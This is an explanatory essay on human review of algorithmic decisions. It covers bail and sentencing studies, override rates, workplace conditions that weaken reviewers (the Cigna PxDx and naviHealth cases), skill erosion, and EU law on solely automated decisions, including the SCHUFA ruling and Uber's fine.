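Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than under the algorithm at the same release rates. They also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than a lottery, but this figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. It rests partly on the odd result that the misconduct rate among released defendants (15.9%) was higher than the estimated rate for all defendants (14.7%). If that is correct, the defendants in jail were on average safer to release than those the judges freed. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, so the gap could be due to chance.

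When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weighting matters because the judges may have worried more about violence than about missed court dates.

The remaining 10% of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a "low-skill" group, who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and a "high-skill" group of everyone else, which may include some judges who are no better than the algorithm. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar risk scores and for defendants with similar records. They differed in how they used private information. Low-skill judges gave more weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, neither of which was a good predictor of misconduct. They gave less weight to warnings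 from court staff, for example that a defendant posed a threat to others, although these did predict misconduct.

The researchers also used the recorded data to model each group's habits, much as Kleinberg and colleagues had done. High-skill judges did better than their group's model, and low-skill judges did worse than theirs. In the framework's terms, U outweighed ε for high-skill judges, and the reverse was true for low-skill judges.

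One source of noise was hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free before trial. Over the next four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate in unrelated cases was 5.6 percentage points lower, while high-skill judges showed no detectable change.

A court could not easily identify the better judges from their CVs. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no significant difference to whether a judge was in the high-skill group. Former police officers were less likely to be in that group, but this may be a coincidence, since the study tested several characteristics on only 62 judges.

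### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers can also deal with selective labels by randomising in which cases the decision-maker sees the recommendation. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on age and criminal history, in a randomly chosen half of first hearings. The assessment came with a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without paying a deposit. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 of these cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

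A decision counts as wrong if the judge demanded cash from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then did not. Nobody can count the first kind of error directly, but the two halves can be compared without doing so because defendants were assigned to them at random. Suppose each half has 1,000 defendants, of whom H would behave well on a signature bond. H is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 do not. She has made H − 600 errors of the first kind and 150 of the second, or H − 450 in total. With the score, she gives signature bonds to 740 people, of whom 610 behave well and 130 do not, which makes H − 480 errors. The score has prevented 30 errors, whatever H is.

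In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in wrong decisions, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Percentages calculated from their case counts show that the score did change some decisions.

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Recommendation was cash bail, judge gave a signature bond | 57% of such recommendations | 48% |
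| Recommendation was a signature bond, judge set cash bail | 15% of such recommendations | 11% |
| Judge set cash bail, all cases | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Following every recommendation would have been worse, with cash bail in 36% of cases instead of about 25%, and Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that many more of the bail demands would have been unnecessary. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a first analysis of the trial, had already suggested that the recommendations were too harsh. Ben-Michael and colleagues also had Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, decide from the same facts, and its decisions were too harsh as well. However, they used only one prompt, and the model is now well out of date.

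*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the whole trial, which enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Among people with a high score for new crime (five out of six), 58% got a signature bond when the score was unavailable and 45% when it was available. Yet 28% of all defendants were involved in new criminal activity with the score and 27% without it, and there was no significant change in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

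Danser and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call their best guesses. The score separated high-risk from low-risk people poorly in that county, and bail itself seems to have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of those arrested. If the second explanation is right, neither a better score nor better overrides could have reduced crime much.

The algorithm did better than most judges in one bail study and worse than the judge in the other, probably partly because the researchers compared different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so their result depends only on how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues took the recommendations as they stood, including a threshold at which the algorithm recommended cash bail far more often than the judge imposed it. An algorithm can rank people well and still recommend bail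 too often. The judges in the two studies also had different opportunities to learn something new. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and almost never included the prosecutor.

### Sentencing, hiring and child protection

The findings of other field studies vary, and most of these studies are also several years old. Virginia introduced a risk score in 2003 to help judges choose offenders who could avoid prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges often overrode the score and that its influence declined over time. In a simulation, following every recommendation to keep an offender out of prison would have led to shorter sentences and fewer people in prison, with slightly more reoffending. But the simulation assumes that imprisoned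 people would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score, so it cannot account for the possibility that judges had relevant information that the score left out.

In the Virginia judges' overrides, age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the score suggested, while Black offenders received longer ones. The leniency is hard to call an error, because a judge may think that prison would make an offender lose his job and do more harm than good, which a prediction of reoffending does not take into account. There is no comparable reason for the harsher treatment of Black offenders.

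Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could hire against the result of a job test. According to Angelova and colleagues, the managers who overrode the test most often ended up with worse hires overall. Hoffman and colleagues measured the quality of hires by how long they stayed in the job, so a manager who deliberately chose brilliant applicants who were likely to leave early would look worse than she was.

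*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) is more encouraging. It examines staff who screen calls about suspected child abuse with the help of a risk score. Because of a technical fault, the software sometimes displayed the wrong score. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account and other records, which is probably why they could tell that something was wrong. This situation is the closest to the knee claim, where the system's conclusion conflicts with a document in the file.

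These results fit the pattern in Vaccaro and colleagues' laboratory data, where adding a person helped when the person was more accurate than the AI. But they are a poor guide to how reviewers treat current AI systems, because most of the tools were short lists of points that a clerk could add up by hand, and none generated a fluent argument for its recommendation. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one randomised field trial of risk scores in court, the one in Dane County. Worledge and colleagues' planned study at the Los Angeles court should provide better evidence because it will involve a language model.

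### Individual judgment and equal treatment

One argument for discretion is that some relevant facts are not recorded in any system. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) discusses discretion as a choice between rules and standards. A rule, such as "twelve sessions a year", settles in advance what follows from given facts, while a standard, such as "medically necessary", leaves more to the person who applies it. The paper suggests that judges might follow a rule in most cases but be able to depart from it when the data contain errors or the case is unusual. It also supports individual judgment where important information, including morally relevant information, is not available for training an algorithm.

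The political scientist Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers need discretion because the situations they face are too complicated for fixed instructions. But he also observed that they have too many cases and too little time, so they cope by developing routines and shortcuts, which in effect become the policy for the people they serve.

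Research on judges suggests that decision-makers who are free to consider everything about a case do not necessarily do so. In an experiment on bail by Dhami and Ayton (2001), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, a rule with only two factors best explained the decisions of about three-quarters of the participants. US courts that claim to weigh up to thirteen factors in trademark cases also seem to rely on two.

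Equal treatment is another reason to limit discretion. If one of the ten reviewers accepts an infection as a medical ground and the other nine do not, whether the patient gets the money depends on which reviewer handles her file. Discretion can also disadvantage particular groups. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) cites evidence from Kentucky, where a risk score was meant to reduce the use of bail. Judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Racial disparities grew, and the total number of releases did not rise.

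An algorithm can be consistent and still unfair, for example if it always refuses patients from a clinic whose letters it cannot read. Accuracy and fairness need not conflict. About a third of the judges that Angelova and colleagues studied produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm among defendants with the same risk of misconduct, and the more accurate judges also tended to be fairer.

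It is hard to limit discretion to good reviewers, because individual skill is hard to measure. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single policy suits all judges, since the best ones improve on the algorithm and most of the others might do better to follow it. Skill was fairly stable over time, as judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with about 600 cases per judge, the estimates of individual skill were generally too imprecise to be reliable. A manager who used them to give or withdraw discretion would often pick the wrong people.

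It makes more sense to limit the grounds for an override than to limit who may make one. An insurer that lets any reviewer correct a fact using evidence in the file could also let any reviewer override the AI on such evidence, and ask for a colleague's agreement when there is none. The knee claim would then pass at once. But the rule would slow down experienced staff, who sometimes sense that something is wrong before they can say what. Some reviewers will also decide on a hunch and look for a fact to cite afterwards, although a colleague can at least check whether the fact is there.

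### What an override rate can and cannot show

Managers like override rates because the software can count them, but the rates don't show whether the overrides were correct. A low rate may suggest rubber-stamping, and a high one may suggest either alert reviewers or a useless system. Suppose two offices each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, a rate of 5%. If the first office overrides exactly the 50 wrong ones and the second overrides 50 correct ones, the first ends up with no wrong decisions and the second with 100.

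In field studies, Angelova and colleagues found no significant relationship between how often judges overrode the algorithm and how well they performed, while Hoffman and colleagues found that frequent overrides in hiring were associated with worse results.

Reviewers may agree with a recommendation without being influenced by it. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where she never saw it. Showing it to her raised the figure by less than six percentage points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the score followed it, but according to the published counts, that is the rate of agreement when the judge did not see it. To measure how much its system influences reviewers, an office needs to make the same comparison by hiding the recommendation in a random sample of cases.

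Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the court studies show no sign of over-reliance, and they think this should calm fears of automation bias. This goes a little too far, because a judge can reject a quarter of the recommendations and still accept too many of the rest. A decision that matches a wrong recommendation looks the same in the records as one that matches a correct recommendation.

Override rates also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Soon afterwards they returned to their earlier behaviour, and misconduct hardly changed. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations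 in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results are consistent with recommendations changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions, perhaps because a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can expect less blame if it goes wrong. An employer can also shift the override rate by making overrides easy or awkward.

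A sudden change in the override rate is still worth investigating. If overrides of physiotherapy refusals double in a week, the scanner may have broken down, or a new reviewer may have misunderstood the policy. Someone has to read the files to find out which.

A better measure is to have a second person independently decide a sample of overridden cases and a sample of cases where the reviewer accepted the recommendation. Suppose this check finds that 70 of 100 overrides were right, so overrides do more good than harm, and that six of 200 accepted recommendations were wrong. If reviewers accept 950 recommendations a day, they miss about 28 errors a day. Neither figure can be worked out from the override rate. The second person can be wrong too, so the office should discuss disagreements before it counts them as mistakes.

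## How workplaces widen or narrow the reviewer's autonomy

Even when the software lets a reviewer override its advice, her employer largely determines how free she is to do so. For example, a reviewer at an insurer who has read a surgeon's letter and thinks the claim should be paid may still confirm the system's advice to refuse it, perhaps because an override means filling in a form and she is behind on her quota, or because her manager questions every payment that the system advised against.

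### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) name four conditions a person must meet to reduce the risks of an AI system. Causal power is the ability to change the system or its effects. Epistemic access is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what to do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. Oversight is effective only if the person meets all four conditions, so an employer can make it ineffective by undermining any one of them.

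A reviewer who has an override button may still lack causal power. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that the workplace disregards. In a claims office, the override button is a pseudo-option if a supervisor routinely reverses overrides without reading them.

A time quota can also limit how often a reviewer can use the override button. Suppose she has 360 minutes for 100 claims, and needs three minutes to confirm a refusal but twelve to override one. Confirming everything would take 300 minutes. Each override adds nine minutes, so the remaining hour allows six. That may be enough on an ordinary day, when about five recommendations are wrong. If the scanner breaks down and fifteen are wrong, she has to leave at least nine uncorrected or miss her quota.

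Reviewers lose epistemic access when files are missing. If the screen shows only the bill, the session limit and the recommendation, even the most conscientious reviewer will not find the surgeon's letter. She may also miss it if it is on page 40 and she has three minutes.

Self-control depends on attention, which a quota of 100 similar files a day wears down. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. They also describe "learned carelessness", in which people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong for a while.

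Targets and fear of blame affect a reviewer's intentions. If her bonus depends on keeping payments low, she has a reason not to look for the letter. When she must file a report after every override but never after agreeing, she may confirm a refusal she doubts if she cannot yet explain her doubt well. She also risks more by wrongly approving a payment than by wrongly refusing one, because an auditor can trace the payment to her, whereas the refused patient may never complain.

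The four conditions come from argument rather than experiment. Together they are almost true by definition, because someone who knows about an error, wants to correct it and can do so will usually correct it. The conditions still help identify why oversight fails, as two cases from American health insurance illustrate.

### Fifty refusals in ten seconds

In 2023, the US news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported how the health insurer Cigna refused certain claims. In many US states, a doctor employed by the insurer must review a claim before the insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to a company doctor.

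According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files, and one former Cigna doctor said signing 50 took ten seconds.

It takes 100 hours to issue 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each, but it would take 20,000 hours at four minutes each, the Los Angeles court's pace for default judgments.

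One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 blood test had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna wrote to him that the test was medically unnecessary. An independent doctor who later read his medical record disagreed, and Cigna paid. As in the knee claim, the evidence for paying was in documents that a quick reviewer would not have seen.

The Cigna doctors described in the report mainly lacked epistemic access, the knowledge of a case needed to judge it. They also received a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared, which rewarded speed. The report does not cover what happened to doctors who insisted on reading a file, so it is unclear how much power they had to refuse to sign.

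Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team developed the system, defended it by saying that reviewing small claims used to cost more than paying them, and that checking each refusal by hand would require many more doctors. Former executives put the cost of processing an ordinary refusal at a few hundred dollars. The expense of human review had therefore protected patients whose claims were too small to be worth contesting.

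In 2014, Cigna estimated that adding a nerve test to the PxDx list would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each refusal had still cost a few hundred dollars to process, Cigna would have lost money on the change.

Cigna disputes much of this account. It says that PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks, and runs after treatment, so nobody goes without care. It says that the treating doctor can correct the diagnosis code and resubmit the claim, and that most patients have no extra costs. It also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes do not match and have no incentive to refuse them. Cigna denies that the software uses AI or even an algorithm, and it repeated the denial about an algorithm in court (Cigna, 2025).

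These replies suggest that the harm is more limited, since a refused vitamin D test is less serious than a refused operation. But the 94% consists of claims that no doctor had to look at, so it doesn't show how carefully doctors reviewed the other 6%. Cigna did not answer the journalists' detailed questions about the numbers. A doctor who has to sign without seeing the file is also in much the same position whether or not matching codes counts as AI.

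### Within 1% of the prediction

Staff at naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, knew about their patients but were under pressure to meet a target. The company manages care after hospital treatment, including stays in nursing homes. Its algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with the records of six million other patients to predict when the patient can leave (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024).

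In a 2023 series for the medical news site STAT, Ross and Herman described a nursing home patient whose stay the algorithm had predicted would last 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited this figure to argue that she no longer qualified for coverage, and her payments were refused two days later. According to STAT's summary of the series for the Online Journalism Awards, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted days, and employees risked dismissal if they didn't follow the predictions almost exactly. Some employees objected, according to the summary, that the technology was displacing their medical judgment even when patients obviously still needed care.

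UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the algorithm was merely a guide. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that it was not used for coverage decisions and that its predictions were "estimates only". This may describe the official procedure correctly, but if employees can lose their jobs for departing from an estimate, they will probably treat it as a decision.

The effect of a 1% target depends heavily on where a company applies it. Suppose nH Predict is right on average, with a mean stay of 16.6 days, but its error for individual patients has a standard deviation of eight days (an invented figure). Across 100,000 patients, the errors largely cancel out, so the total will almost certainly fall within 1% of the prediction even if staff ignore the algorithm and give every patient exactly the care they need.

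A case manager with 50 patients who does the same will meet the target only about 12% of the time. One per cent of her patients' predicted days is 8.3 days in total, so if a single patient needs another two weeks, she has to send someone else home early to stay within the target. A company could therefore set a target that is harmless across its whole business and still leave its staff almost no discretion by applying it to each of them.

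It is hard to say which of the four conditions a threat of dismissal undermines. The case manager can recommend a longer stay, knows that her patient needs one and wants to help. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so by their definition she still has causal power. One could argue that she lacks self-control, for which they require her to be free "in a relevant sense", or that fear has changed her intentions. Either way, she has lost reviewer autonomy, because she can no longer follow her own judgment without risking her job.

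### Where the lawsuits stand

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue in March 2025 (Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). Under the patients' insurance plans, a medical director was to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that its process met this requirement because doctors controlled the software. Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

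The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) came before the summary judgment stage, although Hilton calls it a partial summary judgment. At that earlier stage, a judge mainly asks whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true, so Drozd did not find that Cigna's doctors had signed refusals without reading them.

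Three of the patients had to drop out of the surviving legal claims because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not refused their insurance claims, and they had no evidence to the contrary. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that patients in such cases often find it difficult to prove that an algorithm handled their claims. A refusal letter signed by a doctor does not show how long the doctor spent on the file.

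In *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, both sides in the case asked the court to give the two remaining plaintiffs until 29 October 2026 to argue that they should represent a larger group of patients. The court had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar lawsuit over PxDx is under way in Connecticut, and the two cases share witnesses. In *Cigna can't escape US allegations of illegal AI use*, Swift (2025) reported in March that suits against UnitedHealth and Humana over AI in coverage decisions were also continuing.

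### Blame without control

Signing a decision can also expose the reviewer to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots had to fly a plane that the automation usually flew. Much of the public discussion then focused on their mistakes. The operator of the Uber test car, who had 0.2 seconds' warning, was in a similar position.

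In an office, the crumple zone is often the person whose name is on the decision letter, who takes the blame for choices made by others. Cigna's managers chose the PxDx list and the software for signing in batches, but patients saw a doctor's name, and ProPublica published several of these names. Sterz and colleagues treat causal power, epistemic access and self-control as the conditions for moral responsibility as well as for effective oversight, which helps in judging how much of the blame is fair. A reviewer who could not open the file is not responsible for missing the surgeon's letter. She may still bear some responsibility for signing a review she knew had not taken place, though less if she would have lost her job for refusing.

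Having no real choice may also change how reviewers feel about their work. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt they knew less, and saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash, than those who had one. If this also holds for case decisions, reviewers will feel less responsible for the results when their office removes their discretion but keeps their names on the letters, even though outsiders will blame them. This is only a guess, because overseeing a drone is quite different from reading claims.

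### The organisation in the loop

Employers can widen autonomy as well as narrow it. Herrmann builds on earlier work with Pfeiffer on predictive maintenance, which argued that companies must keep "the organization in the loop" as well as a human. Many plant operators will not ignore an alert to replace a pump unless they know that the company will support the decision. If the pump then fails, everyone can see who ignored the alert, but nobody gets into trouble for replacing a pump that would have lasted another year.

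Herrmann's chapter describes what management has to provide, beginning with rules on who may intervene. In the claims office, a rule could let any reviewer pay a claim of up to €1,000 based on a document in the file, and require a colleague's agreement above that. A reviewer who knows this limit does not have to guess whether her manager will object to her paying the €420. Some laws also require employers to give reviewers this kind of authority.

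Allowing employees to intervene is not enough to make them do it. Herrmann wants staff training and team leaders to prepare and encourage them to intervene, and colleagues and supervisors to recognise it when they do. Employees should also use the written records to discuss interventions and the AI's shortcomings in their teams. If the ten reviewers meet for half an hour a week to go through a few overrides, the meeting takes 300 minutes of working time, enough to review 30 claims properly. But if three reviewers mention unreadable letters from the same clinic, the office may discover a fault that each of them had taken for a one-off.

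Other people also need to know when someone intervenes. In Herrmann's example, a homeowner overrides a burglar alarm, and the security service must then be able to verify that it was the resident. In the claims office, the telephone staff should see at once that a reviewer has overturned the refusal of the knee claim, or they may tell the patient that she will get nothing. Managers also have to check whether interventions were reasonable and whether the limits they set still make sense, for example whether a hold on a claim ends too early or too late.

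Herrmann derives these tasks from the literature and from examples, and does not test whether they change what reviewers do. Managers can easily fulfil some of them without changing how they treat reviewers. For example, a manager can announce that she supports overrides but still ask an irritated question about each one, and her questions will influence reviewers more than the announcement. The office could check whether new rules affect what reviewers do by comparing how often they correct planted errors before and after the change.

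### Checking as a job

Reviewers also have to spend whole days on this work. Faas and colleagues asked twelve participants who had checked an AI system's exam grades what the task had been like. Several felt bored, tired or useless. Some felt the AI had given them extra work, although others liked the prospect of saving time.

Many participants were unsure what their job was and slipped back into grading, which they had all done before. Nobody had made clear how far they were responsible for mistakes, and some took full responsibility on themselves. One participant said that somebody had to be responsible for a grade, and that it could not be the AI. According to Faas and colleagues, participants felt so responsible that they were willing to finish the work in their free time.

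A sense of purpose seems to have helped one participant, who concentrated on finding students whom the AI would wrongly fail and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away. A claims reviewer may likewise find it more satisfying to reverse a wrongful rejection than to stop an unjustified payment, which could make her better at noticing the first kind of error than the second.

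Faas and colleagues combined these findings with SMART, a psychological model of good work, to produce twelve points for designers to consider. The acronym stands for stimulating work, mastery, autonomy, relationships with others and tolerable demands. To reduce monotony, they suggest giving reviewers a varied mix of cases. They also suggest showing reviewers what difference an intervention made, such as how many students passed because of it. A claims office could tell each reviewer once a month how many of her overrides a second reader had confirmed, and which errors she had missed. This would provide some of the feedback that case decisions usually lack.

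They warn that these aims can conflict. Participants liked sharing odd answers with colleagues and wanted more contact with the people affected. But a reviewer who feels closer to patients may find it harder to cope with the number of claims. Two of the four groups removed the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it tempted them to regrade everything. Removing such a button would be risky for claims, because refusals would go out unless someone stopped them.

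The participants were aged 20 to 32 and did the checking only briefly, with no real grades at stake. The study cannot show how people feel after a year of such work, or whether a more satisfying job leads them to find more errors.

### Skills that fade

A reviewer may also lose the knowledge she needs. In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm whose employees had relied for years on software that automated their accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. The employees remained accountable for the results but gradually lost their understanding of how to produce them. The loss became obvious when the firm stopped using the software and they had to do the work themselves.

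Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. The more people rely on the software, the more complacent they and their managers become. They pay less attention to what it does, do less to keep up their own knowledge and check the results less carefully. Their skills decline, which makes them rely on the software even more. Employees and managers may both fail to notice, because the work still gets done.

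This is one firm's experience, and not every lost skill matters. Few claims offices need people who can add long columns of figures by hand. But a reviewer has to be able to decide from a surgeon's letter whether an infection is a medical ground for more physiotherapy, and she may lose that ability if she reads only the system's summaries for three years. New employees are at greater risk of lacking it, because they may never have decided a claim without a recommendation.

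An office can slow this decline by having reviewers decide some claims without seeing the recommendation. If each reviewer does this for five of her 100 daily claims and takes ten minutes on each instead of 3.6, she spends 32 more minutes a day, or about 9% of her review time. The office could choose the five at random and compare them with the other claims to measure how much the recommendations influence reviewers.

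### Why managers want quotas and reasons

Managers have good arguments for limiting autonomy. A claims office without any quota would let the queue grow, and a patient who waits three months for a correct decision may stop her treatment in the meantime. Reviewers who choose their own work also do not always choose what matters most. In Faas and colleagues' study, some participants concentrated on the answers that were easiest or most fun to check. Sterz and colleagues mention that people in badly designed jobs may override a system to feel needed.

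Requiring reviewers to give reasons can restrain such overrides. A reviewer who wants to pay a claim because the patient wrote a moving letter has to find a ground in the policy, and she will probably notice if there is none. Written reasons also help reviewers treat similar patients alike, since colleagues can see what one reviewer accepted as a medical ground. Muney, defending Cigna, argued more broadly that everyone gains when insurers refuse unneeded care and costs fall. That is true when the care is unneeded, but someone has to read the file to establish whether it is.

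The drawbacks come mostly from how managers apply these controls. A quota that counts every claim equally penalises reviewers for overrides. If an override takes twelve minutes and a confirmation takes three, the office could count each override as four claims, so that correcting an error would not put the reviewer behind. The office would then have to check a sample of overrides, because a reviewer could otherwise meet her quota with careless ones.

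The office could also require a one-sentence reason for every override and for one in ten confirmations, chosen at random after the reviewer has clicked. Reviewers could then no longer count on avoiding paperwork by agreeing with the system. At a minute each, the reasons for confirmations would take about nine minutes a day. Performance targets should use the share of decisions that a second reader finds correct, because a target for agreement with the system would count paying the knee claim as a mistake.

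## What the law requires of the human in the loop

A reviewer depends on her employer for time, files and permission to disagree with the system. Several laws require employers to provide some of this. These laws differ in what the reviewer must know, what she must be able to change, what she must do, and whether she acts before a decision takes effect or only after someone complains.

### A decision based "solely" on automation

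Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The EU's Court of Justice treats this right as a ban, so nobody has to invoke it. An automated refusal to pay a bill that an insurance contract covers would almost certainly fall under the ban.

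Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's commentary, lists three exceptions to the ban. A company may automate a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

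The rules are stricter for health data, which the knee claim contains. The insurer needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, and a contract alone is not enough. Section 37 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows insurers to decide automatically when they grant the customer's request or apply binding fee rules for medical treatment. In the second case, a customer who doesn't get everything she asked for must be able to turn to a person. A German insurer could therefore let its system pay the €420 without review. It would have more trouble defending an automatic refusal, since a limit of twelve sessions in a private policy is hardly a binding fee rule.

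Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes the decision, the patient loses the article's right to human intervention. A reviewer who confirms the refusal after a glance could therefore leave the patient with fewer rights than if nobody had looked at the claim. This gives an insurer that wants to avoid the rule a reason to hire such a reviewer.

The EU's data protection authorities tried to close this gap in guidelines they adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. They wrote that a company cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and she should consider all the relevant data. By this standard, a reviewer who sees only the bill and the session limit does not take the decision, even if she believes she does. The same should be true if the surgeon's letter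 is in the file but she never opens it, though a regulator would need the software's access records to find out that she hadn't.

In a case brought by Uber drivers, an Amsterdam district court accepted in 2021 that Uber employees had decided to deactivate several drivers for suspected fraud, so the decisions were not solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in 2023 because Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic, or explained what qualifications they had. The court expected Uber to prove that its reviewers influenced the decisions, whereas patients suing Cigna in the United States over refused insurance claims have had to find evidence that an algorithm handled their claims.

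### When a score is already the decision

One organisation can also calculate the score while another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the result to banks. After her bank refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA what her score was based on. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

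The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The court gave "decision" a broad meaning and relied on the German court's finding that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The decision is then solely automated, whatever the bank's clerk does afterwards, because a computer calculates the score without human help.

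The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank made a decision, the customer could ask only the bank for the reasoning behind the score, which the bank usually doesn't know. SCHUFA would know the reasoning but would have no duty to explain it.

The ruling does not define how much reliance is "strong", and a high refusal rate among applicants with low scores can overstate it. If a bank refuses 960 of 1,000 such applicants, but its clerks would have refused 900 of the same people without seeing the score, the score changed at most a small share of the decisions. To measure the score's influence, the bank could hide it from its clerks in a random sample of applications, as the Dane County trial did with the judge.

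It is also unclear how far the ruling applies inside a single company. In the knee claim, the insurer uses its own system and its own reviewer, so it should be able to explain both. That weakens the concern about a gap between two organisations, but not the concern that a human signature might conceal an automated result.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring process in which an AI system reads the CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. If 500 people apply and the recruiter sees a shortlist of 20, nobody has looked at the other 480. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 is meant to cover, so these 480 applicants have a good argument that the system alone rejected them.

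### Uber's €825 million fine

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions it said were made without human involvement (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covered incidents between 2018 and 2022. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands.

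Uber's systems temporarily deactivated a driver's account for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated it if the ratings stayed low. The driver earned nothing through Uber while the account was inactive. The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22, and had also breached Article 13 by telling drivers too little about the automated decisions. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to the "complete absence of human intervention".

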